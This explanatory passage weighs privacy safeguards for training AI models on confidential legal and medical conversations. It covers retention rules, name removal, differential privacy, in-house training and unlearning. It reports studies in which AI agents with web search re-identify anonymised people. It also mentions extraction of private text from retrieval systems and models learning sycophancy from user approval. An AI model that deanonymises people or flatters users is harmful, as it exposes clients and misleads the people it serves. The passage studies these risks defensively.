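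Blanche says prosecutors should test choices such as zero data retention. They should ask whether the choice was reasonable given the risks, and whether the company kept other evidence. They should also ask whether independent staff could reconstruct an agent's actions across several systems and companies, and whether the company could preserve evidence once an investigation began.

Robinson gives the example of an agent that changes the price in a supplier contract, emails the supplier and books the order overnight. If the deal led to a criminal investigation and nobody had kept the agent's instructions, the company might not be able to show whether an employee had told the agent to do something illegal.

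The DOJ memo does not ban zero data retention. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the memo creates no new legal obligations and requires no particular recordkeeping procedure. But prosecutors will consider a company's controls when deciding whether to bring charges, so a company that deletes everything has a reason to document why.

Federal agencies have less choice about what they delete. Under the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, relying on an AI tool's answer in a decision may create a federal record, though using the tool does not in itself create one. An agency may destroy such a record only on an approved schedule, although it can discard some short-lived records as soon as it no longer needs them. If the provider stores nothing, the agency has to save such an answer itself.

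A company can do the same by keeping its own log while the provider keeps none. That satisfies the prosecutor and removes the provider's copy, but an opponent in a lawsuit can still ask the company for the log. In the United States, the company must preserve any relevant entries once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. A law firm is still better off holding the only copy, because it will hear of any demand for the memo and can object that the memo is work product.

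### Removing names and duplicates

A provider that does train on conversations can first remove names and other identifiers. Software does this cheaply, but how well it works depends on the kind of text. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a test in which a model trained on one collection of medical records found only 39% of the names in nursing notes from another. Older tools that look names up in dictionaries found 97%.

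A high success rate can also hide how few kinds of identifier a tool targets. *Morpheus* (2026) discusses a language model that removed 99.2% of the identifying characters from 250 German clinical letters. The model targeted the patient's name, date of birth, identification number and address, but not clinicians' names, dates of care or institutions. When *Morpheus* tested a different tool on Greek records, dates of care and institutions made up 254 of the 271 identifiers that remained.

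Removing every identifier on the list may not hide whom a text is about, because ordinary facts identify people in combination. Suppose a memo without names describes a Colorado pump manufacturer's dispute with a supplier over seals that arrived late in June. Of the 20 pump manufacturers in Colorado, three are in a dispute with a supplier, and only one of those disputes is about those seals. Anyone who can look up these facts can name the client.

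AI agents with web search have made it easier to identify people from text after direct identifiers are removed. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) generated 822 interviews about using AI at work, each based on public information about a real person, and removed the direct identifiers. They then asked 15 configurations of AI models to name the person. The best five succeeded in 47% to 48% of cases.

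The researchers then masked named entities, such as organisations and places, in a sample of the interviews that the models could identify. At least one model still identified the person in 85.3% of them. An attacker would often know which answers to trust, because for the six strongest configurations with web search, 89% to 97% of the names given with high confidence were right.

These interviews were about people who had described themselves publicly, so the rates overstate the risk for most professionals. Wen and Li also examined 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had anonymised and published, and verified a match for 43 of them, or 3.4%. The true share is unknown because nobody outside Anthropic has the list of names. Scientists seem to be more exposed, since their publications describe the same projects they discuss in interviews. In earlier research that Wen and Li cite, an automated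 system identified 9 of 33 scientists.

How well attackers can restore masked details in legal documents depends heavily on what they already know. In *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation*, Charpentier and Lison (2025) had a small open model fill in the masked details of 127 judgments from the European Court of Human Rights. The model restored at most 15.3% of the details exactly when given background material such as court summaries and legal reports, and 57.2% when given the original judgments. An earlier paper, *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling* (2025), warns that such results may be inflated because the judgments are public and the model may have seen them in training.

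In the settlement example, the best-informed attacker is the opponent, who knows the contract, the dates and the sums in dispute from their own files and would recognise the memo even without names. Removing names therefore protects the client mainly from strangers, who have the least use for the $4.2 million figure.

Developers could hide more by replacing true details with plausible false ones. This halved the models' average accuracy in *AgentDoxx*, although some treated the contradictions as transcription errors. Training on the altered text would also teach the next model false facts, which is a serious problem if the text is a clinical note.

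Removing duplicates also reduces memorisation and does not damage the remaining text, but it can miss differently worded conversations about the same lawsuit. To find those, the provider would have to know that they concern the same client, which it may not be able to tell if it has already deleted the names. It would do better to group the conversations by client before removing the names.

### How differential privacy works

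Differential privacy takes a different approach. The developer leaves the memo in the training data but limits how much it can change the model. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one protected unit, such as a single conversation. A training procedure A, which includes some randomness, is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of models that it might produce,

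P(A(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(A(D′) is in S) + δ

When ε is small, training is almost equally likely to produce any given model with or without the conversation, so examining the model reveals little about the conversation. δ allows a small additional difference in probability, and developers usually set it well below one divided by the number of protected units.

Differential privacy limits how much training a model on a document can improve any attack. Suppose an attacker has a one-in-a-million chance of guessing a randomly chosen settlement figure using a model that was not trained on the memo containing it. If δ is negligible, training on the memo raises that chance to at most e^ε in a million, which is 1.1 in a million when ε is 0.1 and 7.4 in a million when ε is 2.

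Developers usually achieve this by changing how each training step works:

1. They pick a random batch of examples and compute a separate gradient for each, which is the list of adjustments to the weights that would help the model predict that example.
2. They clip the gradients by choosing a maximum length C and shrinking any gradient that exceeds it. If C is 1 and the memo's gradient has length 5, they multiply it by 0.2.
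3. They add up the clipped gradients and add random noise to every number in the total. The size of the noise is proportional to C.
4. They divide by the batch size, adjust the weights and update a running total of the privacy loss.

In differentially private training, clipping limits how much one memo can change the model in a single step, and added noise hides whether the memo changed it at all. The model can still learn a pattern that 10,000 conversations share, because their gradients add up while the noise stays the same size. It can therefore learn how lawyers structure a settlement memo without learning what one client would pay.

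Computing a separate gradient for every example takes much more memory and time than ordinary training. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) also objects that the method protects against an attacker who has the weights, whereas a chatbot's users see only its answers. Developers may therefore be adding protection they do not need. The objection is reasonable for ordinary users, but the provider's staff and anyone who steals the weights could examine them directly.

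*Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) sets out two more properties of the guarantee that matter for retraining. First, nothing people later do to the finished model can weaken the guarantee unless they use the original data again, so an attacker who fine-tunes the model on its own answers, as in *Sleeping Secrets*, cannot get past the limit. Second, privacy losses add up when a developer reuses the data. If a provider trains 12 monthly versions on the same conversation with ε = 2 each time, the simple total is 24, which raises the limit to a factor of e^24, or about 26 billion.

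### Protecting a conversation, a user or a client

A strong differential privacy guarantee for each conversation can still give almost no protection to a client whose information appears in many conversations. If ε is 0.1 for one conversation, the simple bound for a group of k conversations is 0.1k.

| Conversations about the client | ε for the client | Ceiling on an attacker's one-in-a-million chance |
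|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 in a million |
| 20 | 2 | 7.4 in a million |
| 200 | 20 | None, because e^20 is about 485 million |

The table leaves out δ, which also gets worse. For 200 conversations, δ grows by a factor of about 4.6 billion, so a δ of one in ten billion becomes 0.46.

*Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) argues that developers should protect each user as a whole, since most users contribute many records. Developers can either apply the group bound or limit the combined contribution of each user's records during training. The second method avoids multiplying ε by the number of records per user.

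A privacy guarantee for each user can be weaker for a client whose information appears in several users' conversations. If five lawyers with separate accounts work on the same dispute and each account has an ε of 2, adding these gives a bound of 10 for the client. An attacker's one-in-a-million chance of success could then rise to 2.2%. To protect the client directly, somebody must label each conversation with the client it concerns. A law firm can do this from its billing records, but a chatbot provider usually cannot.

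A secret may stay safe even when the bound is useless, because the bound describes the worst case. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 on invented facts that appeared up to 60 times in each pass through the data. With an ε of 13 or less per example, the model learned none of them. Even at the strictest setting, an ε of 6, the simple bound for 60 examples would have been at least 360, which is too large to give a useful guarantee.

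### The loss in quality

Google has tested differential privacy on an unusually large scale. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a model with 1 billion weights, trained with differential privacy from the beginning. Its developers chose the training text from a dataset of 13 trillion tokens and used 2,048 specialised chips. The table compares the model's accuracy with that of an ordinary Google model of similar size and of GPT-2 (2019).

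| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Gemma 3 also has a newer design, so differential privacy may not explain the whole gap. General knowledge suffers the largest loss, as expected, because differential privacy suppresses information that appears in only a few places.

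Google could not detect any memorisation in the Gemma model it trained with differential privacy. It gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and checked whether the model's next 50 tokens matched the original, allowing differences of up to 10%. All the earlier Gemma models it tested, which were trained without differential privacy, had memorised some passages.

The formal guarantee is narrower than this result. It limits ε to at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens and counts repeated sequences separately. Some documents could appear up to seven times in the data, so a simple bound on ε for the repeated text is 14. A long memo could also span several sequences.

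Later tests found that private models make incorrect claims as well as leaving out what they failed to learn. Ramesh and colleagues had models write encyclopedia articles and used software to check each claim against the original article. On science topics, 39.5% of claims by VaultGemma, a private model, were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although its training data was older than the articles.

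Applying differential privacy only during fine-tuning did less damage, but could cancel the benefit of the fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned a model with 6 billion weights on recent articles about AI. Its accuracy rose from 32.9% to 37.7% with ordinary fine-tuning, but only to 33.8% with an ε of 16. With an ε of 8, it fell slightly, to 31.6%. A hospital that uses this method to teach a model a rare treatment from its records may find that it protects patients' privacy but prevents the model from learning the treatment.

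Private fine-tuning works better when the aim is to learn a style. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 on clinical notes and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. With private fine-tuning, perplexity fell to between 27 and 33, depending on ε. This was well below the untuned model's perplexity, and it differed by at most 0.1 between training notes and unseen ones. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered perplexity to 7.7 on the training notes, but left a clearer difference between training and unseen notes that an attacker could exploit.

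An alternative to differential privacy is to stop the model from learning to predict identifying details while it learns everything else. *Towards the Anonymization of the Language Modeling* (2025) reports that this gave a better balance of quality and privacy than differential privacy on medical and legal text. However, the method offers no mathematical guarantee of privacy and depends on software that can recognise the identifying details.

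None of these safeguards makes a model less sycophantic. If thousands of lawyers approve of encouraging answers, a model trained with differential privacy can still learn that preference because so many of them share it.

### Training inside one firm or hospital

A law firm or hospital can avoid outside providers by running and training an open model on its own computers. Nobody outside then receives the text, so there is no basis for arguing that the client lost privilege by disclosing it to a provider. The organisation also decides what to log and when to retrain. However, it needs expensive hardware and staff who can run it, and *DP-SelFT* (2026) notes that the open models available for such work may be less capable than commercial ones.

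Memorisation remains a problem and may get worse, because a firm's files are a small dataset and, as Du and colleagues note, developers often train on such data several times. The firm's lawyers also know the clients' names and the standard wording of its memos, so their prompts are more likely than a stranger's to draw out memorised text.

As the American Bar Association warned, a model trained on all of a firm's files can also breach ethical walls, the internal barriers between teams whose clients' interests conflict. A document system can enforce a wall by checking who is asking before it opens a file, but a model's weights cannot do this because they are the same for every lawyer. A lawyer who receives another client's secret may not notice. A hospital's model could similarly reveal details from psychiatric records to a nurse who is not allowed to open them.

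A firm could train a separate model, or a small set of additional weights, for each client. That stops leaks between clients, but most clients have too few documents to teach a model much. In principle, the firm could also use differential privacy with the client as the protected unit, since it knows which file belongs to whom. With only 300 clients, however, the added noise might hide even the habits they all share.

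For most firms, document search is probably a better choice than retraining, because it leaves the model's weights unchanged. Du and colleagues point out that attackers have extracted private text from such systems with specially written prompts. But if the software searches only the files that the lawyer may open, even a successful attack cannot reveal files that are closed to that lawyer. The firm can also withdraw a document by deleting it from the search index and any saved conversations.

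### Deleting text and retraining the model

Deleting a stored conversation prevents later training on it, as long as the provider also removes it from backups and any dataset already prepared. Deletion does not change a model that has already learned from the text. Courts can also delay deletion. In 2025 the court in the newspapers' copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep consumer chats for several months after users had deleted them.

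The only sure way to remove the memo's influence from a model is to retrain the model without the memo or anything derived from it, including synthetic examples. The developer also has to retrain any reward model that used this material. Retraining a large commercial model is far too expensive to do for one client. It costs much less if the memo was used only in a late stage of fine-tuning and the developer kept a copy of the model from just before that stage, because the developer then has to repeat only that stage and any later ones. The developer still has to find every example that came from the memo, which is difficult once it has separated the conversations from their accounts.

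A cheaper substitute is machine unlearning, which trains the model further to suppress particular information. Whether the information can come back depends on the method and the attacker. *Sleeping Secrets* (Li et al.) cites 2025 research in which later fine-tuning restored information that developers had tried to make a model unlearn. It also cites audits that found traces of such information inside models that no longer output it when prompted.

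The researchers' own attack barely worked after unlearning, which is encouraging but shows only that one method withstood one attack. A convincing test would compare the unlearned model with one trained without the memo, but the purpose of unlearning is to avoid the cost of training such a model.

Unlearning is more useful for a closed chatbot than for an open model, since most of the chatbot's users cannot fine-tune it. But the developer has to know what to suppress, so a client who wants the $4.2 million figure removed may first have to disclose it again.

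### Recalling a document disclosed by mistake

Under Rule 26(b)(5)(B) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a litigant who hands over a privileged document by mistake can notify the recipient, who must then promptly return, sequester or destroy the document and any copies. The recipient must also stop using it until the court has settled the privilege claim, and take reasonable steps to retrieve it from anyone they had already given it to.

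Suppose the client's lawyer accidentally sends the settlement memo to the opponent, who pastes it into a consumer chatbot. If the lawyer notices within a week, the opponent can delete the conversation and ask the provider to keep it out of training. This may be enough if the provider takes months to prepare its next model, as providers often do, but not if it retrains its model every few hours, as Cursor does.

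Once a model has trained on the memo, the opponent has nothing to return, and the provider is not a party to the lawsuit. The rule requires only reasonable steps, so a court would probably not expect the opponent to have a commercial model retrained. The Kansas court recognised in *Jeffries* that the practical solution is to prevent the upload.

The client may still keep the privilege. Under Rule 502(b) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a mistaken disclosure in a federal case does not waive it if the holder took reasonable steps to prevent the mistake and acted promptly to correct it. The holder does not have to recover every copy. The court can also forbid the opponent to use the figure, even though the opponent has already seen it. These legal protections can work even if technical attempts to remove the figure fail, but they do not bind a stranger who later gets it from the model.

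### Matching the safeguard to the risk

Even a perfectly private training method does not address a lawyer's concerns about privilege. A hospital that keeps its model in-house can still train it to flatter its doctors. Rewarding accuracy separately from approval is the most direct remedy for sycophancy, but it does not protect confidentiality.

| Safeguard | Memorisation | Pleasing answers | Waiver of privilege |
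|---|---|---|---|
| Contract that forbids training | Prevents it if the provider complies | Keeps this user's feedback out, but the model may already be sycophantic | Strengthens the case for confidentiality |
| Zero data retention | Prevents it, subject to exceptions | Same as a contract that forbids training | Strengthens the case further, though the provider still receives the text |
| Removing names and duplicates | Reduces it; the client may remain recognisable | No effect | No effect, because the provider already has the original |
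| Differential privacy | Limits it for the protected unit, which may not be the client | Little effect on widespread preferences | No effect |
| Training in-house | Keeps outsiders away, but leaks between clients remain possible | No effect by itself | Avoids disclosure to an outside provider |
| Deleting stored text | Prevents future training only | No effect on the current model | Does not undo the disclosure, but leaves less for a court to order produced |
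| Retraining without the text | Removes it | Helps only if the developer also removes the feedback that caused the problem | Does not undo the disclosure |
| Machine unlearning | Reduces it; the text may return | No effect unless that is what the developer targets | Does not undo the disclosure |
| Rewarding accuracy separately | No effect | Reduces them where somebody can check the answer | No effect |
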